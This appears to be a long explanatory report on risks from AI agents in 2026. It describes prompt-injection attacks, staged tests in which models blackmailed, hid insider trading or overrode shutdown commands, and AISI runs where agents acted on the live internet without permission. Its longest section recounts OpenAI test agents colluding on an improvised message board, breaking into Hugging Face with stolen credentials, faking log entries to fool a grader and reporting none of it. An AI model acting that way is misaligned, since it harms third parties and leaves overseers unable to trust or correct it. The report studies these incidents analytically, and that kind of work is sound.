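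Security specialists disagree about the forecast. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel, who thinks swarms could already do billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify considers a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because the internet is made up of so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel calls a malicious swarm far-fetched and says such predictions leave out the steps between the concept and reality.

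Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, says a swarm of agents costs more to run than an ordinary botnet. A botnet costs little once the attacker has hijacked the machines, but agents need a constant supply of computing power. The provider of a commercial model can notice the swarm and cut it off, while attackers who run an open model themselves have to pay for the computing.

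Attackers can make other people pay for the AI by using stolen access keys, as a French-speaking activist did throughout a month-long campaign in one of Anthropic's cases. But the provider can cancel a stolen key, and a swarm spreading across the internet would be much easier to notice than one activist. Lee's argument is a good reason to doubt a lasting takeover of the entire internet, but it is less reassuring about an attack on a few important suppliers, which might need to last only hours.

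A survey of 272 experts by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland also suggests that the danger is substantial. The experts put the chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe within five years at 12%, even with practical safeguards, Rai reports in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*. Catastrophes included financial losses above $100 billion. The estimate combines weapons and cyberattacks, and doesn't show how much of the risk comes from agents.

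### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Attackers without their own agent may be able to take over someone else's. The developer's rules, the user's request and the material an agent reads all reach its language model as text in the same context. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, explain that current models do not reliably distinguish trusted instructions from the rest of this text. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in a web page, email or document, and the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

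Suppose a restaurant's web page contains a hidden instruction. A chatbot comparing restaurants might recommend this one too highly, and the user might have a poor dinner. An agent with access to the user's calendar, email and payment card might send the dinner guests' details to a stranger or pay a deposit into the wrong account. The model has the same weakness in both cases, but the agent's permissions make it more dangerous. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that an attack that produces misleading text in a chatbot can lead an agent to run unauthorised code, leak data or do something irreversible.

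Agents also face more of these attacks because they routinely read web pages, emails and databases. If an agent has a memory, a planted instruction may stay there and affect later sessions.

Qi and colleagues cite a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Criminals have also used prompt injection. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking attacker who planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system and obtained the credentials it held. The attacker then tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never did.

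How often attacks succeed depends on the model, its defences and how persistent the attacker is. Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark by Zhan and colleagues that tested 30 agents on 1,054 cases. Attacks succeeded about one time in four against an agent built on GPT-4, and more often when the attacker reinforced the instruction. Developers have since trained models to give trusted instructions more weight, so this rate does not describe current agents. Syed and colleagues warn against directly comparing results for the newer defences, because they work at different points in the system.

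Even a far lower rate could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each planted instruction has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Developers therefore also need to limit what a deceived agent can do. A spending limit on the dinner agent, for example, caps how much money its owner can lose if an attack works.

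### Small errors in long tasks

Similar arithmetic applies to an agent's own mistakes. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent and never corrected. The probability that it completes n steps without an error is

P(no error) = p^n

At 99% reliability per step, an agent has a 90% chance of completing 10 steps without an error, a 37% chance for 100 steps and less than 1% for 500. To have a 50% chance, it needs 99.3% reliability per step for 100 steps and 99.93% for 1,000. Small improvements in reliability therefore make a large difference to long tasks. Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% raises the chance of completing 100 steps without an error from 37% to 61%.

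Real agents can do better than this because they notice and fix some of their mistakes. If an agent made errors on 1% of its steps but fixed nine out of ten of them, 0.1% of its steps would leave an error, and it would finish 100 steps with no errors remaining about 90% of the time.

Errors also tend not to be independent. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many of METR's tasks suggest that failures cluster in particular tasks. If errors still averaged one per 100 steps but came in groups of five, about 82% of 100-step tasks would have no errors, and the rest would go badly wrong.

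Mistakes can cluster because one leads to more. Qi and colleagues warn that a minor error early in a task can cascade into actions with serious consequences. If the dinner agent misreads the date, for example, everything it does afterwards will be wrong even if it makes no other mistake.

Syed and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes an instruction too literally and deletes active files because their names contain "old". In another of their examples, a loop makes 10,000 unintended calls to an outside service. A chatbot might give equally bad advice about which files to delete, but the user would have a chance to notice before deleting them. An ordinary script can also delete the wrong files, but a programmer can read and test it in advance, while an agent chooses many of its steps as it goes.

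Human checks can limit the damage. At 99% reliability per step, someone who reviewed the work every ten steps would find an error in about one review in ten and would have at most ten steps to undo. This helps only if the agent's actions are reversible. Frequent checks also reduce the labour the agent saves, and Syed and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, in which people start approving requests without looking at them properly.

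### Failures between agents

Agents that work well on their own can still fail when they interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides these failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have compatible goals but fail to work together. For example, two agents managing a company's stock might each correctly detect a shortage and order replacements. Without information about each other's orders, they would leave the company with twice what it needs.

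Conflict arises because agents have different goals. Suppose several companies' agents collect data from the same public website. Each gets its data sooner by sending requests faster, but if they all do so, the website crashes and none gets any data. Making each agent better at serving its own company would not solve this and might make it worse.

Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. For example, two shops' pricing agents might learn that both shops earn more when neither cuts its prices. Customers would then pay more, even though nobody had told the agents to fix prices. Agents can also cooperate against their supervisors, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did when they exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI had not authorised.

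Testing every combination of agents quickly becomes impractical as their number grows. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 1,000 form almost half a million, not counting larger groups. Using one agent to check another helps less if both run on the same model. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, together they would miss only 1% if their misses were independent, but still 10% if they always missed the same errors. Syed and colleagues also warn that agents working as peers may converge on a wrong answer.

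### Attack and defence

Agents that can find a way into a system can also help its owners fix the weakness. In August 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber to approved security professionals. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI says the model found previously unknown flaws in the engine behind Google's Chrome browser, which Google then fixed. AISI spent two weeks using several leading models to search for weaknesses in a test copy of its research platform. The team found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

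These examples show that AI can help defenders, but not that it will help them more than attackers. The balance depends partly on spending. In AISI's simulated attack, Mythos Preview got further when it had more computing power. Drew Breunig, cited in Willison (2026), concludes that if this continues, defenders will have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them.

Defenders have some advantages over attackers. They can inspect their own code, and a software company can fix a flaw once and send the repair to every customer. But an attacker may need only one flaw that the defenders missed.

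Finding flaws also helps only if people install the repairs. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers find 20% of them and defenders independently find 90%. If customers install only half the repairs in time, attackers can expect to have 11 usable flaws. If defenders found every flaw, that number would fall only to 10, but if customers installed every available repair in time, it would fall to 2.

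Many organisations are slow to replace or repair old systems. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations signed an open letter warning that there might be only months left to strengthen defences. According to Rai, the letter named hospitals and public institutions among the organisations that often rely on outdated software.

Agents can also help attackers adapt more quickly. The Russian-linked group in Anthropic's report used agents to rebuild its malware automatically whenever a security product detected it. Each detection therefore gave defenders less time than it would have if people had to rebuild the malware.

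The time available to defenders depends on how soon attackers get equally capable models. Companies can give defenders early access to a new model and block suspicious users, but they lose that control when a comparable open-weight model appears, which anyone can download and run. Sabin cites Anthropic's head of threat intelligence as saying that some of the attackers stopped by Claude's safeguards have already switched to open models. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in AISI's cyber tests. AISI has since found a smaller gap, but it does not know whether open models will soon match the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they took six months to do so, a hospital that needed a year to replace an outdated system would be exposed for the last six months of that year.

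## What have AI agents done without permission?

In July 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave some of its agents problems that had no solution, and about 700 agents went on to attack another company. A chatbot that cannot solve a problem may give a false answer, but its user can ignore it. Later in July, agents being tested at AISI acted against real people and organisations. Before these incidents, most of the evidence that agents exceed their authority came from fictional test scenarios written by researchers.

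### Staged tests

In the best-known of these scenarios, from Anthropic's agentic misalignment study of June 2025, a language model acted as an assistant with an objective to meet for a company. It read an email revealing that an employee who might get in its way was having an affair, and Anthropic reported that the model used the affair to blackmail the employee. The company and its staff were fictional, so nobody was harmed.

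In one similar experiment, a model managing a stock portfolio received an insider tip while its manager was pressing for better results, and it sometimes hid its use of the tip from the manager. In another, researchers told models to shut themselves down halfway through a set of maths problems. Some models overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that studies like these cannot support strong claims about how AI systems behave. The paper comes from AISI, which takes the risk seriously. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe famously signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers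 had unknowingly prompted Nim's signs.

Summerfield and colleagues think AI research similarly relies on striking anecdotes. In one often-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat it seldom mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model.

They object that the blackmail study's scenario pushed the model towards blackmail. Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The result shows that a model can produce blackmail, but not how often it would do so in a real office, where it could also ask for help or give up.

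Summerfield and colleagues also think that an alarming story can make an ordinary result hard to recognise. Nobody would worry if a model wavered between two desserts after researchers told it to recommend one and then said the other was better. A model that has to finish its maths problems and also shut down faces the same kind of conflict, but people describe its wavering as resistance to shutdown.

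The comparison is a fair account of what may be happening inside the model, but it leaves out the consequences. If an agent ignores a stop command because its instructions conflict, the person who gave the command still cannot stop it. The critics have a stronger argument about frequency, since a rate measured in one invented scenario is weak evidence of the rate in any other setting. They do accept some results, including those of a study in which models played chess against a strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which the critics regard as good evidence that it hacked the game.

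### AISI's runs on the open internet

AISI accidentally obtained a count from a more realistic setting. From 25 to 28 July 2026, it ran 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. According to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes, AISI found 19 instances of agents acting on the live internet without permission. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that the 19 actions came from 10 of the runs. Agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and agents using GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI investigated after it noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems on 28 July.

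One of the Claude agents tried social engineering (manipulating people rather than software), according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes AISI as finding "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" of a severity it had not anticipated.

Ten of 122 runs is about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15% if the runs were independent. The rate comes from two challenges under conditions that AISI's *Incident Report* calls deliberately permissive, and it would probably be much lower for an agent booking restaurants. The split between the two models does not show which is safer, because one run could produce several actions and the models may not have had equal numbers of runs.

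AISI identified five factors that may have contributed. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI had disabled some of the developers' cybersecurity safeguards and deliberately given the agents internet access, without explicitly telling them what not to do there. Clearer instructions might have prevented some of the actions. But a human security tester would hardly need a written rule against attacking strangers, and an employer could not list every such rule in advance.

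Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests of its own.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known incident was an attack by AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a benchmark called ExploitGym. The benchmark gives each agent a piece of software with a known flaw, and the agent must use the flaw to break in and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks in July 2026 and turned off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

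Some of the tasks were impossible because the stated flaw could not be used to break in. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but the agents all installed software from the same internal service, where some noticed traces of the others. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used the service to leave a message asking for ideas. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), more than 50 agents joined this improvised message board within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

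The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, and they could have submitted these flags for full marks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check their records and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI was not running such a grader, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive one.

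The agents organised the work among themselves. One agent with a large computing budget took over from the board's founder and, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances, such as deliberately crashing the software they were meant to attack to see whether an easier version would replace it.

The agents' search for information about the grader led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July, an agent found working login credentials that people had left exposed online. The next morning, agents used another technique to get private data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds more stopped what they were doing to join in. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, and over 90% of them took part.

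OpenAI says the agents ran commands on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to some systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took some private data and used another victim's hosted application as a base for the attack. One agent realised it could delete or restart Hugging Face's running machines and did not, citing the ethical risk, but it kept using stolen credentials.

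The evidence for this incident is unusually good, though it has limits. Hugging Face detected the break-in before anyone knew who was responsible. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 agent transcripts. METR took no payment for the work, but it accepted free computing credits, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. METR relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details of the break-in and did not check OpenAI's own report.

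The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. METR found errors in these agents' work and could not rule out that some of the agents had misled it.

### Whether the agents knew

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

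METR's later findings support Carreira about the agents' aims but contradict the headline about what they knew. The models write out their reasoning before they act, and METR found that agents often described the attack in that reasoning as outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing. One agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

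No agent reported the attack to a human. METR found only three to six agents that considered reporting what other agents were doing. Some of these reasoned that reporting was not their job, or that they had no way to do it.

Summerfield and colleagues would urge caution about interpreting the agents' written reasoning, because researchers dispute whether such reasoning reflects what produces a model's behaviour. An agent might write that something is unethical because people write such things in similar situations. The same doubt applies to the agents' motives, because the investigators used the reasoning to infer them. It does not affect the evidence of what the agents did, including that 700 attacked a company and none alerted a person.

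The agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained faked entries, all of them small trials as far as METR could tell. In the cases METR saw, the stated purpose was always to fool the automated grader, and there were only rare and weak signs of agents trying to avoid detection by people. The technique is close to the deception of overseers that Bengio and others worry about, but the purpose is different. Even so, faked entries could mislead a developer that relied on the same records to find out what its agents had done.

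OpenAI says the agents carried out the attack to find solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to understand the grader. When METR classified the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 mentioned information about the grader or access to it, and 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' records, so most mentioned both. If METR is right, the agents mainly wanted something more general than the answer to one task, since a way to fool the grader would work on every task.

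### Missed warnings

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and did not act on others. OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training, stuck on tasks whose files they cannot reach, look for unauthorised ways to get them and start leaving one another notes |
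| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator control of the shared software service; staff investigate an alert and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The service fails under the agents' activity; OpenAI replaces it, blocks the known weaknesses and restarts testing |
| 8–13 July | Agents find a new weakness, set up another message board and attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who carried it out |
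| 19–21 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to trace the attack to its own agents, inform Hugging Face and announce its findings |

OpenAI therefore did not connect the break-in with its own agents until more than a week later. By then, the attack was over. Most of the leading agents had stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

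On 19 July, after those agents had been stopped, agents running on a different internal model at OpenAI found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service. An agent whose run has ended can still affect later ones through what it leaves in shared systems.

### Bengio's explanation

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio attributes this behaviour to how companies train their models. He points to the goals that models pick up from human writing, and to reinforcement learning, which developers use to make models better at reasoning, completing tasks with tools and behaving in ways that human raters approve of.

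Bengio hypothesises that a model trained in this way behaves as if it were seeking whatever training rewarded, even after the rewards stop. He also hypothesises that a larger model trained for longer is better at finding actions that achieve its goals, including ones its developers did not foresee. He therefore expects misbehaviour to become more severe as models improve, unless developers change the principles behind their training.

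OpenAI's review of its own training supports part of this account. In one exercise, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent took control of the underlying system, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that cheating and this kind of probing both became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model in the Hugging Face attack. This evidence comes from the training of particular models, so it does not show that each new generation will behave worse than the last.

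Bengio's account would also predict the agents' long effort to fool an imaginary grader. The coin experiment raised doubt about whether trained agents pursue reward at all, but these agents behaved as though their score mattered, even in a test, where it would not have changed them.

Their cooperation is harder to explain. Bengio argues that agents with overlapping goals have reason to communicate, which explains why agents shared information that might help everyone, but explains less well why some gave up their own chance of success. Some of those had little to lose, because they thought seeing a forbidden flag had already ruined their chance. But at least one agent agreed to end its run for the group while it still had a very large budget, although METR couldn't determine how that experiment turned out.

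OpenAI also thinks that training its models to work together through an official tool taught them to cooperate more generally. This fits the self-sacrifice better than a drive to maximise each agent's own score does. In either case, the behaviour came from training for persistence and teamwork, which customers want because they make agents useful on long tasks.

### Whether faulty tests were to blame

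A milder interpretation is that developers ran badly designed tests with the safeguards off, and that little damage resulted. OpenAI calls the attack "an outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Out-Law notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to advertise the models' power.

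The publicity theory is weak because Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement before OpenAI came forward, and AISI is a government body with no model to sell.

OpenAI has better evidence for its claim that the conditions were unusual. After the attack, it measured how often a model would compromise outside systems during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that customers use. In another experiment, a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the attack. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

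A hundredfold reduction may still not be enough when a company runs very large numbers of agents. Suppose that, without safeguards, 5% of agents would attack an outside system. Among 20,000 agents, that is 1,000, and a hundredfold reduction would leave 10. A single agent started the message board that made the Hugging Face attack possible. Those 10 would still have to get past other protections, so the danger would depend on how well the protections worked together.

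In May, agents also acted without permission during tasks unrelated to hacking, which counts against blaming the hacking tests alone. One agent was filling in a spreadsheet and, when it could not open the linked files, tried to break through the software service to reach the internet. Another needed a protein database and used someone else's exposed login token to look for it.

The agents had no permitted way to finish these tasks, as with the ExploitGym ones. Summerfield and colleagues criticised the blackmail scenario for this feature, which does make the result of a staged test hard to generalise. But OpenAI repeatedly created the same condition by accident, and users will too whenever they give an agent a broken link or ask it to book a table at a restaurant that has closed. An agent may usually report the problem, but developers cannot assume that impossible tasks will be rare.

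Safeguards for customers do not cover everything a developer does with its models either. Companies train new models before the protections for them are finished, and they sometimes turn protections off to test what a model can do. The most capable agents are therefore likely to run for some time under conditions closer to those in July than to those of a released product.

The faults in the tests explain how the agents got the opportunity to attack and why nobody stopped them, but not why so many agents attacked.

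### How common such behaviour is

The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary on the organisation's incident monitor, reports over 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June. The count comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs with funding from AISI.

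The increase in reports is a reason to investigate, but it does not establish that agents are becoming less obedient. The category is broad, including systems that lied or ignored instructions as well as ones that escaped their users' control. The number of reports also depends on how closely people watch their agents, which the news about Hugging Face probably encouraged, and on how many people use them. If 30 million agent sessions produced 300 incidents one month and 60 million produced 600 the next, the count would double while the rate stayed at one in 100,000.

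The July tests do provide rates, which vary greatly with the circumstances. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were 3.5% of the total if OpenAI launched 20,000, and a smaller share if it launched more. But among agents already on the message board, more than 90% took part. An average over all the agents would have given little warning of this. Agents running on the same model tend to respond to the same message in the same way, so a developer could see good behaviour in thousands of separate runs and still face hundreds of agents misbehaving together.

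IST puts three incidents from the summer, involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, at Level 2 on its 0-to-4 scale of loss-of-control risk. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines Level 1 as warning signs only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 as isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that point to the same problem. The July cases fit neither definition neatly, since they began in tests and reached real systems.

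### What follows for claims about catastrophe

The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence that agents will seek some forms of power without being instructed to. In METR's sample of 100 agents, 66 said they joined partly because they might gain shared infrastructure or credentials. These were useful for many tasks, and the theory of instrumental goals broadly predicts that agents will seek such resources. The agents were skilled enough to break into a working company, and their developer did not realise they had done so for over a week.

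The argument for catastrophe requires much more. Carlsmith's fourth premise involves over a trillion dollars of damage, and his fifth involves the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity. The agents in July were trying to pass a test. They mostly dodged security checks that blocked their next step, and the investigators found no plan for lasting control. Many agents could not clearly explain how the attack would help them. Activity fell sharply when the leading agents stopped running.

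The agents' narrow aims are less reassuring about ordinary accidents, because an agent could damage a hospital's computers while looking for something else, without wanting control of them. Some agents showed restraint, including one that vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to a dataset, but METR found that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did.

It is still unclear whether more capable agents would go further. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether these agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, and OpenAI has locked away the model behind the attack.

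## How much harm could AI do without being an agent?

Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking applies only to systems that make plans and understand what power would bring them. But a person can supply the planning, the understanding and the desire for power. Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no aims of its own. Its makers spent years planning and gathering intelligence, and the software did the damage they designed it to do. A far more capable AI could also do harm that people had planned, without being an agent.

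### When a person supplies the goals

In Nick Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people. Suppose instead that the machine is just as good at the tasks it receives, but cannot form a strategy or understand its own situation. A man who wants power directs it. He divides his plan into tasks, decides what to do when something goes wrong, hides the work from the authorities and uses each success to pay for the next stage. If he wins, everyone else permanently loses control of the future, as in Bostrom's version.

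One objection is that the man and the machine together plan, pursue a goal and understand power, so the example still involves an agent. People who make the argument reply that it still matters where the planning happens. A man directing a machine has to give it instructions, move money and buy equipment, and investigators may notice any of these. Police, courts and access controls already exist to stop people, while nobody has a reliable way to stop an AI from forming dangerous goals. A person can also direct only a limited number of systems at once.

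This reply shows that the two dangers call for different precautions, but not that they are equally serious, and parts of it suggest that agents are worse. If plots led by people are easier to detect and can't grow beyond what their leaders can supervise, replacing the leader with an agent removes both protections. Agents that obey their users already weaken the limit on supervision. The hackers whom Anthropic caught in 2025 spent a few minutes directing Claude for every few hours that it worked.

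The argument also includes a prediction that AI will become superhuman at dangerous tasks well before it can plan strategically, so people's misuse of it will be the earlier threat. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 makes a long gap between the two look less likely. The agents involved could organise hundreds of others over several days, although their plans were narrow and often confused. Still, the thought experiment shows that AI could cause a catastrophe without having its own goals. How likely such a catastrophe is depends on what people can do with the AI they have.

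### Biological weapons

A contagious pathogen can kill far more people than its maker could reach, and it needs no direction after its release. Few people want to commit mass murder, and those who do rarely have the expertise to make a biological weapon. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Dario Amodei, who fears that AI will change this because it "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". In this scenario a person has the goal and does the physical work, while the AI only has to answer questions.

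Test scores support his concern. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use AI with novices who had only the internet. Participants worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as the others (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also did better than experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The study was small, with ten people from non-scientific backgrounds doing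 the written problems and 47 with scientific training doing the programming ones.

These results concern only written answers. A researcher on a later laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), recalls that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts in their own specialities, but it was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

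Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

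Only four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. AI users did have higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect, but it makes a very large one unlikely.

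The trial could easily have missed a real effect on the core tasks, because so few people in either group finished them. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The tasks also left out much of what an attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the steps into one project.

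The models' mistakes were part of the problem. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the think tank RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* reports. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. If bad advice held the novices back as much as poor manual skills did, better models could help more. The trial is therefore a weak guide to how much the models of late 2026 could help.

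In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera argues that help with some steps leaves the project nearly impossible for an unskilled person, because every step has to succeed. In her example, seven steps with a 50% chance each give a 0.8% chance of overall success. Her arithmetic is right, but it also shows how partial help could matter. If AI raised three of the seven steps to 90%, the overall chance would rise to 4.6%. That is still low for any one attacker, but if 100 people tried, the expected number of successes would rise from about 0.8 to about 4.6.

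In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, a study linked to the trial, forecasters expected a weaker connection between laboratory skill and disaster. They judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if fivefold uplift were found in the future.

### What developers concluded in 2026

Developers have become less confident that their models don't add to the risk of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic now treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons of this kind. In June 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its next threshold, which concerns novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also said that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards.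 Anthropic believes, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gives limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons.

Outside reviewers agreed that the successor model, Mythos 5.1, probably did not cross the threshold for novel weapons. But they objected that the decision relied heavily on the opinions of a few experts and that Anthropic had published no independent assessment. Both complaints are fair, since Anthropic is judging its own product on evidence that others can't fully check. Still, Anthropic has a commercial reason to understate the danger, so its admission that the judgement has become harder deserves some weight.

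Research on novices may also miss the people who matter most, because someone who already has laboratory skills can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview with PhD-level biologists, those with the model scored 0.64 on average on a planning exercise, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, although even the best plans were not fully workable. A laboratory trial with experts would be more informative than another with beginners.

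### AI that designs biology

Some of the most worrying biological AI is even less like an agent than a chatbot is. Biological design tools learn from genetic or molecular data and produce new designs, much as an image generator produces pictures. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. These viruses don't attack people and could have medical uses. The article adds that a relatively small model trained on the right data can do this, so limits on the largest AI systems might not cover it.

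A design tool has no goals, so removing goals would not make it safer. The danger depends on who uses it and whether they can make what it designs. RAND recommends several layers of protection, including restricting access, screening orders for materials and detecting misuse. These measures target people and supplies, so they would work in much the same way whether someone used a design tool, a chatbot or an agent.

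AI doesn't have to be an agent to help with a biological attack, but agents could make one easier. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices made the results worse. An agent that decided for itself what to look up, checked its own answers and ordered supplies would depend less on its user's judgement. It would still need someone to do the laboratory work, or access to automated equipment. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an agent has ever started a biological weapons project, obtained materials for one or carried out unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous pathogen.

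### Persuasion

A system that only talks could also do harm by changing what people believe. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that measured this across almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

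The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

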